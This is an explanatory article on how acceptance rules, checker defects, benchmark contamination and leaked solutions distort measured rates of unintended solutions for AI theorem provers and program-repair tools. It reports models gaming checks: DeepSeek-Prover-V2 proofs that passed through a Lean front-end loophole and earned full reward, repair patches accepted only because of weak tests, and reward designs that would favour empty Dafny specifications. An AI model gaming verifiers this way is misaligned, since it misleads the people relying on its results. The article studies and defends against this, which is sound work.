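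Acceptance rules are the conditions a proof must meet, besides passing the checker without errors, to count as a solution. They vary between provers and between benchmarks, so two generations of provers can have different unintended-solution rates even on identical statements.

### Between a clean compile and a proved theorem

| | What a lenient rule lets through | What a strict rule refuses |
|---|---|---|
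| Placeholders | A file with gaps, as long as Lean reports no error | Any proof that depends on a gap, even through another theorem |
| Extra axioms | A proof that assumes something the file merely asserts | Any proof that needs more than Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compiled code | A proof that runs a compiled program and relies on its answer | The same proof, because its correctness depends on the compiler |
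| Altered statement | A proof of any theorem with the right name | A proof whose statement differs from the original |
| Software around the kernel | Whatever the front end or REPL reports as finished | A theorem that the kernel has not checked |

Lean's placeholder for a missing proof is the keyword `sorry`, which lets mathematicians leave a gap and keep working. Lean issues a warning and treats the unproved statement as an axiom, so other proofs can cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks instead use `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available to other proofs.

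The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by computation. The kernel can do such computations itself, but slowly, so the tactic compiles them to machine code and adds the result through an extra axiom. The compiler is far larger than the kernel, and known bugs in it have led to proofs of false statements. A strict rule rejects every proof that uses `native_decide`, even for true statements such as 2 + 2 = 4.

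Errors in the software around the kernel are harder to anticipate. *NanoProof* (2026), about an open-source prover, describes an older REPL that did not have the kernel check everything that individual tactics filled in. The prover found 12 incorrect proofs that this REPL accepted on miniF2F's 244 validation problems. If each was for a different problem, they would have added about 5 percentage points to its score. The developers instead checked all the prover's proofs directly in Lean. Such defects still turn up. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes one that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

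### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, April 2025), which presented a prover in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large model solved 49 of 658 university competition problems from PutnamBench. The small one solved 13 that the large one missed, raising the total to 62. The paper described this as an unexpected skill and printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix.

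A reader on the Lean community's forum noticed within a day that these proofs seemed to establish nothing of substance. Other users in the thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), then found a similar proof in DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions, for the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

All three proofs relied on a defect in Lean's front end, while the kernel worked correctly. DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0. In versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches for useful lemmas could leave a hidden placeholder when it found none. Combined with a second error, this made Lean drop the theorem before it reached the kernel, without the usual placeholder warning.

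Some apparently strict checks would also have missed the problem, according to *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025). Recompiling the files would not have exposed it. Exporting the finished proofs to a separate checker would also have failed, because the bad theorem was never among them. Using Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem would have worked, but only because the output would have shown that the theorem did not exist. A strict rule therefore has to confirm both that the required theorem is present and that everything present is valid.

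DeepSeek's training gave a reward of 1 for each proof that passed the check, so a loophole proof received the same reward as a real one. Forum users disagreed about how much the model had learned to exploit this. One said the model only had to try the tactic once to discover the reward. Rute was surprised that the model didn't use the trick more often, since it seemed to work on any problem.

The corrections changed the scores only slightly, and not all of the changes came from the Lean defect:

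| Result | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F validation set, one group of algebra problems | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 | Probably the removal of the loophole proof |
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | Two flawed formal statements |

George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the large model's 49 proofs with an independent tool, and all of them passed. He then read the statements and found two that were much easier than the original problems. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected versions, the total fell to 47. A reader who knew only that the score dropped after the defect was found could easily blame the defect rather than the two faulty statements.

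The revised paper acknowledges that the small model used the defect on several PutnamBench problems, so the combined total of 62 was too high. The headline score of 88.9% on miniF2F's test problems did not depend on any of the three proofs.

Under the same rules, at least 2 of the small model's 23 accepted PutnamBench proofs used loopholes, compared with none of the large model's 49. If stronger provers exploited more gaps, one would expect the opposite, but this evidence is weak. If two loophole proofs fell at random among the 72, both would land in the small model's group about one time in ten. The models also worked differently, since only the large one wrote out its reasoning before each proof. The loophole proof on miniF2F probably came from the large model, because the corrected row is in its results table.

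### SafeVerify and comparator

SafeVerify, the tool that Tsoukalas used, takes two compiled files, one with the target theorems and placeholders for their proofs, and the other with the submission. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it checks that the submission proves the targets, replays the proofs and allows only the three standard axioms. Its developer adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions. SafeVerify rejected the loophole proof because the theorem was missing from the compiled file.

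Comparator, a newer tool from Lean's developers, works similarly. The user supplies a challenge file with the theorem, a solution file and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator builds the files in a sandbox, which limits what submitted code can do to the rest of the system, then exports the result and replays it through the kernel. According to Comparator's Reservoir page, it can also run a second, separately written kernel called nanoda, which may catch a bad proof that the first kernel accepts because of a bug.

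Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but caution that it does not solve every problem, citing the DeepSeek defect. They may be too pessimistic about that example, since a tool that looks for a named theorem in the solution should detect when the theorem is missing. Neither tool can check whether the statement expresses the intended problem.

Independent checking became more common between 2025 and 2026, though practice still varies. According to Rute, DeepSeek seems to have relied on the REPL alone at first. The system in *Magenta* (2026), which alternates between informal mathematics and Lean, uses SafeVerify, keeps the theorem statement fixed and rejects proofs with forbidden keywords. Lean's own 2026 benchmark verifies submissions with comparator and pins each part of the checking software to an exact version on Reservoir.

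According to its documentation, Axiom Math's *comparator* service is a slower, more thorough version of the company's ordinary proof check. The service supports only Lean 4.21.0, so a valid proof written for another version may fail.

### Assumptions and trivial specifications in verified code

Verified code needs similar rules. In Dafny, an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, so, like an extra axiom, it can let a false result pass. A tool can also change the program it is supposed to verify, or write a specification so weak that any program meets it.

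*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Its reward shows why such rules are necessary. A model received 0.05 for output that the software could read, 0.15 more if it compiled and 0.30 more if it verified. The remaining 0.50 depended on how many wrong input-output pairs the specification ruled out. For example, a good specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list should rule out an answer of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

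Without further safeguards, a specification that guarantees nothing would pass verification and receive a reward of 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would receive only 0.20. Training could therefore favour the empty specification. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues gave zero reward for trivial specifications, `assume` statements or changes to the program. They did not test these safeguards separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

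Their results do show that the choice of measure can change the apparent trend. SpecRL's reward gives credit for each wrong input-output pair that a specification rules out. For comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave full credit if the specification was at least as strong as a reference one, and none otherwise. The share of its programs that verified rose by 44% relative to the model before this training, but the share of wrong pairs that its specifications ruled out fell slightly, from 18.2% to 17.6%. Both measures improved with SpecRL's reward.

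Rules for verified code also have to cover the program itself. SafeVerify rejects functions marked as partial or unsafe in Lean, because a function that never finishes could otherwise satisfy its type. Its Reservoir page warns that SafeVerify does not catch certain keywords, including one that substitutes a different implementation, and suggests searching the source for them.

Penalizing `assume` statements can make a new tool use fewer of them even under a lenient evaluation, regardless of how strong the tool is, just as training against test exploitation can reduce that behavior.

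### Old and new provers under both rules

Suppose an old and a new prover attempt the same 500 statements, all of them faithful. Under lenient rules, the old prover has 200 accepted proofs and the new one has 400. One in ten is a loophole proof in both cases, and strict rules catch four fifths of the loopholes without refusing any good proofs. The invented unintended-solution rates per accepted proof are:

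| | Lenient rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old prover | 20 of 200 (10%) | 4 of 184 (2.2%) |
| New prover | 40 of 400 (10%) | 8 of 368 (2.2%) |

If each prover's developers used the rules common at the time, the published rates are 10% (top left) and 2.2% (bottom right). The rate seems to have fallen by more than three quarters, although it is the same within each column.

The published difference has two parts:

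new strict − old lenient = (new strict − old strict) + (old strict − old lenient).

The first part compares the provers under the same rules, and the second is the effect of changing the rules for the old prover. Here the first part is zero, so the rule change accounts for the whole fall of 7.8 percentage points.

The published rate can fall even when the new prover is worse under both sets of rules. If it had 50 loophole proofs instead of 40, and the strict rules rejected 40 of those 50, its rate would be 12.5% under the looser rules and 2.8% under the strict ones. Both are higher than the old prover's rates under the same rules, but the published rate would still fall from 10% to 2.8%.

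As with stronger test suites, stricter rules make the new prover look worse when researchers use them to audit proofs already accepted under a lenient rule. In the table, such an audit would flag 32 of the new prover's 400 accepted proofs, or 8%. If nobody audited the old prover's proofs, the rate would seem to have risen from 0% to 8%.

Audits depend on developers releasing their proofs. The DeepSeek loopholes were discovered because the developers had released proofs for others to read, and a prover with the same loopholes but no released proofs would have appeared to have none. An audit may also miss loophole proofs that developers have already removed. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked 438 DeepSeek proofs for miniF2F and found no hidden placeholders. The original paper had reported 439 solved problems, and the difference is probably the loophole proof that DeepSeek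 had since removed.

Changing the version of Lean can unintentionally change the acceptance rules. A prover that runs on Lean 4.20.0 or later cannot benefit from the DeepSeek defect, so it may have a lower rate of unintended solutions than its predecessors for that reason alone. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem in one comparison by testing DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in the same environment as its predecessor, V1.5. But that environment used Lean 4.9.0, which still had the defect, and they had to leave out 9 of the 658 PutnamBench problems because they did not work in that version.

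### Valid proofs that a strict rule refuses

A refused proof may still be correct. The *ProofGate* audit covered 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover. All passed a rule that allowed proofs by compiled code. Under the strict rule, all 438 of DeepSeek's proofs still passed, but only 186 of Kimina's 197 did. The 11 that failed were exactly the proofs that used `native_decide`.

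Counting these 11 as unintended would raise Kimina's rate from zero to 5.6%, lower its score on the 244 test problems from 80.7% to 76.2%, and widen DeepSeek's lead from about 8 points to about 13. But the audit did not show that any of the 11 theorems was false or that the compiler had made a mistake. Kimina might also have found other proofs if its developers had ruled out `native_decide` from the start, so the lower score may understate what it can do.

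Whether such a proof is unintended depends on what the task's designers wanted. Someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true may be willing to rely on the compiler. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) banned automatic solvers on problems about equivalent arithmetic expressions because they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning. An automatic solver could prove the theorem without demonstrating that reasoning.

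Some refusals have purely technical causes. When SafeVerify's developer first checked DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions, one number theory proof failed to compile, but it passed on a computer with more memory. Researchers should therefore report refusals by cause: a missing or unchecked proof, an extra assumption, reliance on compiled code, a banned method or a technical failure. A single total would combine missing proofs with correct proofs that were refused only because the computer ran out of memory.

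As with archived patches, researchers can recheck every generation's saved proofs under a common rule, using one checker and one list of permitted axioms. If the old prover used a method that this rule forbids, they need to rerun the prover under the common rule or report its results under both the original rule and the common one.

Rechecking is also possible only if the developers released the proofs. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that its largest model solved up to 90.4% of miniF2F, but the *ProofGate* audit found that the files released as its proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, with placeholders for the proofs.

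## Contamination of benchmarks by training data

A repair tool can also get a patch accepted because the developer's fix was in its model's training data. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in training data, affects some generations of tools far more than others. GenProg has no training data, and Prophet learned from a limited set of human patches. Current tools use language models trained on huge collections of public code, and the models' developers often keep the contents of those collections secret.

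Many benchmark fixes were public before the language models in newer tools existed. Defects4J came out in 2014 and draws on popular open-source Java projects. In SWE-bench, Aleithan and colleagues found that more than 94% of the issues predated the training cutoffs (the dates of the latest training data) of the models they studied. Durieux and Martinez suspected that developers tuned early tools on Defects4J. If so, those tools had some exposure too, but this tuning can't make a tool reproduce a particular fix.

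### Remembered fixes and remembered tests

Suppose a tool with no memory of a benchmark's 100 bugs gets patches accepted for 50 of them, and 20 of those patches are unintended. The rates change if the tool remembers something about 20 bugs chosen at random:

| What the tool remembers about 20 bugs | Accepted | Unintended | Per accepted patch | Per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
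| The developer's fix | 60 | 16 | 27% | 16% |
| The tests' expected answers, but not the fix | 60 | 36 | 60% | 36% |

In the second row, the tool reproduces the correct fixes for 20 bugs. It does as well as before on the other 80, where 16 of its 40 accepted patches are unintended. In the third row, it writes the expected answers into the code for the same 20 bugs.

More generally, let a be the share of bugs with an accepted patch when the tool remembers nothing, and u the share with an unintended one. If the tool remembers the fix for a share m of the bugs, its rate per accepted patch is

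(1 − m)u / (m + (1 − m)a),

which is always lower than the original u/a. The rate per bug falls too, from u to (1 − m)u.

The second row is probably the more common case in program repair. Once developers fix a bug, every later version of the program contains the fix, so it is likely to appear many times in a model's training data. The tests are often in the same repository, but a model that has memorized both can reproduce the fix without special-casing the tests. Contamination therefore most likely makes the newer tool's unintended-solution rate look too low.

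Contamination can raise the rate of unintended solutions when the published solution is itself unintended. DeepSeek's first release of miniF2F proofs included a proof that exploited a loophole, and a later prover that trained on those files could have learned the trick.

A remembered fix counts as an intended solution, but it is weak evidence of how the tool will handle new bugs. A team whose bugs have no published fixes should expect the 40% unintended-solution rate in the first row, even if the tool's benchmark rate is 27%.

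### Measuring what models remember

In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) tested nine open models on the corrected files from five bug benchmarks. For comparison, they collected files from repositories created in 2024, which the models were less likely to have seen.

One measure, negative log-likelihood, shows how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −log p over the text's tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. CodeGen-multi, the oldest model, averaged 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the new Java files. These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 86% and 43% per token.

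The other measure was completion. Ramos and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the next five tokens exactly. Some of their results were:

| Model | Defects4J | New Java files | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-multi, 6B | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 64% | 53% | 11 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 48% | 47% | 1 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 64% | 50% | 14 |
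| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 51% | 41% | 10 |

(B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

The new files are needed as a baseline because much code is predictable even to a model that has never seen it. The excess on Defects4J was smaller in the newer families than in CodeGen-multi, but within a family it grew with model size. A researcher who compares a small and a large model from one family to isolate the effect of strength may therefore also be comparing different amounts of memorization.

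Most fixes change only a few lines, so a model trained on only the buggy file would score almost as well. These scores therefore don't prove that a model memorized the fix, but some outputs are stronger evidence. For example, given the first 11 lines of an excerpt from one corrected Defects4J file, CodeGen-multi reproduced the next 12 exactly, including a comment.

A benchmark's release date is also a poor guide to what a model could have seen. CodeGen-multi completed 65% of the sequences from SWE-bench Lite, which was released after the model. The projects are older than the benchmark, and some of the fixes date from 2017.

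In *Learned or Memorized?*, a later study, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about Defects4J. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, making progressively larger changes to the inputs and recording the biggest drop in performance between successive levels. They reasoned that performance should drop sharply after a small change if a model has memorized the answers, but gradually if it understands the problem. Defects4J had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks. They suggest that the models may be generalizing from Defects4J instead of reciting it.

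The two studies can both be right. They tested mostly different models, and a model may still recall a text it has seen hundreds of times after small changes to the prompt. A model that does badly on the unchanged input would also get a low score without any understanding, because its performance has little room to fall. Djiré and colleagues note that a high score can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorization. Correcting an unintended-solution rate requires knowing how many accepted patches came from memory, which neither method measures.

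### Defects4J with the code rewritten

Rewriting the benchmark's bugs gets closer to that number. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, built Defects4J-Trans by changing the code around each bug while keeping the program's behaviour, including the fault. They applied five rules to bugs that developers had fixed within a single function:

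- Rename the variables.
- Turn `for` loops into `while` loops and the reverse.
- Replace `switch` statements with a series of `if` statements.
- Insert up to three pieces of code that can never run.
- Negate conditions twice, so that `if (x)` becomes `if (!(!(x)))`.

Eleven open models each wrote 200 candidate patches per bug, for both the original and the rewritten version. On average, the number of bugs with a correct patch was 49.5% lower for the rewritten versions than for the originals, and the number with an accepted patch was 42.9% lower.

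Li and colleagues do not report the change in the correct share of accepted patches, but it follows from their averages. The share is multiplied by (1 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.429), or about 0.885, so it falls by roughly a ninth. Adding up the paper's counts for all 11 models gives the same result:

| | Original bugs | Rewritten bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with an accepted patch | 1,366 | 780 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 861 (63.0%) | 435 (55.8%) |
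| Bugs with only unintended patches | 505 (37.0%) | 345 (44.2%) |

The unintended share rose by 7 percentage points overall, and by 2 to 12 points for each of the 11 models. But the per-task rate fell. The models attempted the same bugs both times, and the number of bugs with only unintended patches dropped by about a third because the models got far fewer patches accepted.

The same counts show how familiarity could distort a test of the dose-response claim. Two of the models, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct and OpenCodeInterpreter, came in sizes of 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. On the original bugs, the larger versions had unintended shares 15 and 12 percentage points lower than the smaller ones. On the rewritten bugs, this apparent benefit of size was about a third smaller, at 10 and 8 points. Li and colleagues think the larger models had overfitted more to the original dataset, but each share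 is based on only 51 to 133 bugs, so chance could also explain the change.

A second experiment held the model constant and varied the tool around it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRepair*, ran DeepSeek-V3 alone and inside two repair tools. ReinFix looks up related code and past repairs, while CausalRepair shows the model which statements ran during the failure and returns test results to it. The shares of bugs with an accepted patch but no correct one, calculated from the paper's counts, are:

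| Tool | Original bugs | Rewritten bugs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 42 of 188 (22%) | 68 of 165 (41%) |
| ReinFix | 116 of 352 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| CausalRepair | 52 of 365 (14%) | 35 of 324 (11%) |

All three rows use the same model, and so the same training data, but only the model on its own got worse. Its unintended share was lower than ReinFix's on the original bugs and higher on the rewritten ones. One explanation is that a model relies on familiar code when it has little other information, and relies on it less when it has test feedback and extra context. If so, subtracting a fixed amount for each model won't correct for contamination.

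In the Defects4J data of Williams and colleagues, the older tools had no correct patch for 51% of the bugs they patched, compared with 16% for the language model RepairLLaMA. Correcting RepairLLaMA's figure for contamination by 7 points, the average shift in Li and colleagues' experiment, would leave most of that 35-point gap, while a correction of 19 points, the shift for DeepSeek-V3, would remove more than half of it. Finding out which correction is closer for RepairLLaMA would require running it on the rewritten bugs.

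### What else rewriting changes

Even these corrections may be too large, because rewritten code can be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to memorization. It can contain double negations and branches that never run, which few programmers write. Li and colleagues saw many models repeatedly edit the inserted dead code or the altered conditions instead of the fault.

They also marked the faulty lines in the rewritten code for four of the models. The correct share of these models' accepted patches rose from 57% to 69%, above the 64% for the original bugs without marking. So the rewriting may have lowered the correct share partly by making the fault harder to find. This could also explain why CausalRepair held up so well. Its list of statements that ran leaves out the inserted dead code, so its prompt directs the model away from one of the obstacles the benchmark adds.

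*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used only code rewrites that people had rated as natural, such as synonyms for variable names and `i += 1` for `i++`. Seven models each received ten prompts per bug, and the study measured the share of prompts that led to an accepted patch. After the rewrites, the average share on Defects4J fell by 4 percentage points for GPT-4o, the smallest drop, and by 16 for Llama 3.1, the largest. For one bug, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded with all ten prompts on the original code and with none after the rewrite.

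Neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor GPT-4o did worse on rewritten versions of GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023 that models have probably seen less often than Defects4J. If rewriting had made the bugs much harder, performance should have dropped on both sets, so this result suggests that the drop on Defects4J came from familiarity with the original bugs. But the result is based on 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o, and the performance of the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell more on GitBug-Java than on Defects4J.

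De Koning and colleagues could check this more directly with the study's four open models, because they could compute how surprising each file was to each model. The average drop was largest for the most familiar files. For three of the models, it was also larger for the least familiar files than for those in between, which memorization can't explain.

Part of the drop may come from how the study selected bugs. It kept only those that a model had solved at least once in the original version, which favours lucky first results. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10% on every bug. Its average on the bugs it solves at least once in ten tries will be about 15%, and a second run on the same code would bring it back to 10%. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, and if all its bugs were equally hard, this effect alone would lower its rate to about 8%. The effect is much smaller for Claude,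 which succeeded with 77% of its prompts on the original bugs, so its drop of 5 points is better evidence.

The study also counts accepted patches without checking whether they are correct, so it can show that familiarity raises a tool's apparent strength, but not how familiarity changes the share of unintended solutions.

Rewriting a task can also fail to stop a model from using what it memorized, which makes the corrections for contamination too small. In the Defects4J bug Lang-61, a text search uses the full capacity of a buffer instead of the length of the text it holds. A model that has learned this explanation can still apply it after the variables are renamed. Once a rewritten benchmark is public, later models can train on it too. A more thorough remedy is to use tasks created after a model's training.

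### Solutions leaked in the issue text

Using tasks dated after a model's training cutoff does not help when the task description contains the answer. Aleithan and colleagues checked 251 accepted patches, which SWE-agent had produced using GPT-4, against the developers' fixes and the discussions on GitHub. For 82 of the patches (33%), the issue's description or comments gave the solution. One issue for SymPy, a mathematics library, included the exact code needed. The proportion was also about a third in SWE-bench Lite (18 of 54 patches) and SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112).

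Solution leakage of this kind is different from memorization. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the model has legitimate access to the text during the evaluation, so a training cutoff can't remove it. Tasks with suggested fixes are realistic for a team whose own bug reports often suggest fixes, but they are a flaw if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a tool can work out a fix from an ordinary bug report.

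Leaked fixes lower the unintended-solution rate in the same way as remembered ones, because they add correct patches that required little work. Aleithan and colleagues traced another 78 of the 251 patches to weak tests. That is 31% of all the accepted patches but 46% of the 169 without a leaked solution. On Verified, the same exclusion raises the rate from 22% to 33%. (These figures assume that the patches with leaked solutions were correct.)

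The fall in the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%, often attributed to removing the suspicious patches, combines the effects of the leaks and the weak tests. It also reflects 35 patches that SWE-bench had marked as successful but that Aleithan and colleagues left out because the logs did not confirm that all tests had passed.

Solutions leaked in issue text bias a comparison between generations if weaker tools depend on them more, even when every tool receives the same text. Suppose 60 of 500 issues contain their solution, and a fifth of each tool's accepted patches for the other issues are unintended solutions. Suppose also that no accepted patch for a leaked issue counts as unintended. An old tool with accepted patches for 40 leaked issues and 80 others then has an overall rate of 16 in 120, or 13%. A new tool with accepted patches for 55 leaked issues and 345 others has a rate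 of 69 in 400, or 17%. This bias makes the newer tool look worse, whereas memorization usually makes it look better.

Solutions leaked in the issue texts are easier to remove as a confound than memorization. Researchers can read the texts once, mark the leaked solutions and exclude those tasks for every tool. They can also detect some leaks automatically by submitting the task text as the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar check on another benchmark, where an agent that merely repeated its instructions exposed real defects.

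### Low scores as a defence

Developers of repair tools sometimes cite low success rates as evidence that their models did not rely on memorized solutions. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, present a debugging system that assigns more language-model agents to harder bugs. Its highest success rate on Defects4J was 32.5%. They argue that a model retrieving memorized solutions would succeed almost every time, so the models must have produced the patches by reasoning.

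The low rate rules out a model that remembers every fix and can always retrieve it, but not one that remembers only some of the fixes. A model that recalled the fixes for 15% of the bugs and solved a fifth of the rest by reasoning would have a success rate of 32%, and nearly half of its successes would come from memory.

Models can also memorize a benchmark and still repair few of its bugs. In *Memory-Efficient Large Language Models for Program Repair with Semantic-Guided Patch Generation* (2024), a CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters scored 49 out of 333 (15%) on repairing Defects4J bugs. It belongs to the same family as the model that completed 82% of the Defects4J sequences for Ramos and colleagues, though it may not be the same variant. Correcting a buggy file is a different task from continuing a correct one. A repair prompt contains the faulty code, which may lead the model to reproduce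 the fault.

Majdoub and colleagues also cite Ramos and colleagues' finding that newer models memorize less. That finding covers the Llama 3 and Mistral families, but ASAD's models also include DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3 and GPT-5. Ramos and colleagues still found cases where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced parts of solution files from little context, and they warn that a low completion score does not prove that a model has memorized nothing.

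Their last argument is that ASAD does better than fixed teams of agents at every level of difficulty, which they would not expect if memory drove the results. Running several tools on one model helps by keeping the training data constant, but a system that plans, retries and reviews its work may also give the model more chances to recall a fix. The results for DeepSeek-V3 show that familiarity can affect tools built on the same model to different degrees.

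If ASAD remembered even a modest number of fixes, excluding them would raise its unintended-solution rate. It had accepted patches for 277 Defects4J bugs and correct ones for 223, so 54 bugs (19%) had only unintended patches. If 50 of the correct patches came from memory, the rate on the other 227 bugs would be 24%. If 100 did, it would be 31%, the same as the overall rate of FixAgent, an older system that ASAD appears to beat by a wide margin. FixAgent's model may have remembered fixes too, and it isn't possible to tell from their success rates which system relied on memory more.

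## Time-split and freshly mined task sets

A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training ended. Researchers can therefore avoid most contamination with a time split, which uses only tasks newer than the training data of every tool being compared.

### From cutoff dates to a common task set

For program repair, the method has five steps:

1. Find each tool's training cutoff, including any later fine-tuning, and take the latest one. If one model's data ends in June 2025 and another's in March 2026, both models get only tasks created after March 2026.
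2. Collect tasks whose problem and solution both became public after that date.
3. Rebuild each program as it stood before the fix and run the tests. At least one must fail.
4. Apply the developer's fix and rerun the tests. The failing tests must now pass, and the others must keep passing. Repeat this several times and drop any task whose results vary.
5. Run every generation on the remaining tasks with the same budget and no access to the fixes, then judge all accepted patches by one standard.

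Most candidate tasks fail at one of these steps. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to issues in Python projects. Basic filters left 153,400, and 21,336 became working tasks. One common obstacle is that an installer fetches the newest version of a library, which may no longer work with the old code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a package server that offers only versions released before the task's date.

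Even with a time split, tasks are newer than each generation's data by different amounts. In the example above, a task from April 2026 is one month newer than the newer model's data but ten months newer than the older model's. The older model may fail because it doesn't know a recent library, even if it searches well.

### Dated sets for program repair

Wu and Zhang (2023), in *ConDefects*, collected faulty programs from AtCoder, a programming contest website. They looked for contestants who had submitted a wrong program and later an accepted one that differed by a single statement. Users can filter the dataset by a range of difficulty and a range of dates. Each date is that of the contest problem rather than the submission, which matters because other people's correct programs may be online soon after a contest ends.

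For *GitBug-Java*, Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024) searched 51,276 changes to Java projects and kept 199 bug fixes. They ran each candidate five times without internet access and removed 100 that needed a connection or gave inconsistent results. Two authors rated the rest and removed another 29, mostly changes that only reorganised code or added features. Of the final 199 bugs, 81 come from a single project.

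| Set | Tasks | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| ConDefects | 1,254 Java and 1,625 Python programs | October 2021 to September 2023 |
| GitBug-Java | 199 Java bugs | January to October 2023 |
| SWE-bench-Live, first release | 1,319 Python issues | January 2024 to April 2025 |
| SWE-rebench leaderboard | 860 Python issues by June 2026 | Monthly batches |

The first two sets were new to the language models of their time, but neither covers a period that is new to a model trained in 2026. They still suit comparisons among older tools. Researchers who want newer bugs can mine them with the software behind GitBug-Java. *GitBug-Actions* (Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus, 2023) describes this software, which reruns projects' own automated test pipelines.

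SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench add tasks automatically. Zhang, He and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both SWE-bench Verified and their own newer set, SWE-bench-Live. The agent solved 43.2% of the Verified tasks and 19.25% of the Live tasks. They see the gap as a possible sign of overfitting to SWE-bench.

Memorisation probably explains little of that gap. This version of Claude dates from February 2025, and most of the "new" issues are older than that. The agent's success rate also stayed fairly steady across quarters, whereas a model that had memorised fixes should do better on the older ones. Difficulty is a more likely cause. People had screened the Verified tasks but not the new ones, many of which need large fixes. The agent solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files, and none of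 those whose fix changed seven or more.

SWE-rebench gives every model the same simple agent and runs each one five times. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues' results include two releases of one model, DeepSeek-V3, which allows a small comparison of generations:

| Tasks | December 2024 release | March 2025 release | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.2% | 39.7% | +4.5 |
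| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.1% | 21.7% | +2.6 |
| SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | 21.9% | 21.3% | −0.6 |

The newer release's lead falls from +2.6 to −0.6 as the tasks get newer. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the variation between runs is also large enough to explain it.

### Fresh theorems

In theorem proving, the equivalent of a new bug is a theorem that nobody has proved in Lean yet. Mathematicians who formalise a large result often state all the steps first and mark the unproved ones with `sorry`. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 active projects in January 2026 and tested provers on 1,000 of the most recent. Gemini Pro 3 filled 11.0% with one attempt per gap and 20.5% with 32. A fixed list of Lean's automatic tactics filled 8.4%.

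An earlier set, miniCTX, also takes theorems from real projects, but their proofs are already published. Letson and colleagues chose open gaps so that provers could not have memorized a proof. This makes step 4 impossible, because without a reference proof nobody knows whether a gap can be filled. A gap's statement may also depend on a definition that the project's author hasn't finished checking, in which case a valid proof could be an unintended solution.

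A recent date on a file doesn't guarantee a recent problem either. Of the 1,000 gaps, 48 come from benchmark repositories, a category that includes miniF2F and PutnamBench. Those problems come from old competitions, and their solutions have long been public.

New competition problems have more reliable dates because the organisers keep them secret until the contest. However, someone has to formalise them before provers can attempt them, which creates new opportunities for misformalisation. The sample is also small, since the International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems a year and the Putnam competition has twelve. If a prover had accepted proofs for all 18 and two were unintended, its unintended-solution rate would be 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 33%.

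Researchers can also generate new theorems instead of waiting for them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this with small Turing machines, simple model computers that either halt or run forever. The prover has to show whether a given machine halts. For machines with few states, mathematicians know the maximum number of steps a halting machine can run, so a program can find the right answer by running the machine one step past that limit. There are more than 16 million machines with three states, so a randomly chosen one is unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Once the method is public, though, a prover can still train on other machines of the same kind.

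DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 57.5% of these theorems, while Goedel-Prover-SFT proved none of the 200 it attempted. The rate of unintended solutions per accepted proof is undefined for a prover with no accepted proofs, so a fresh set that is too hard for the older generation can't be used to compare this rate across generations.

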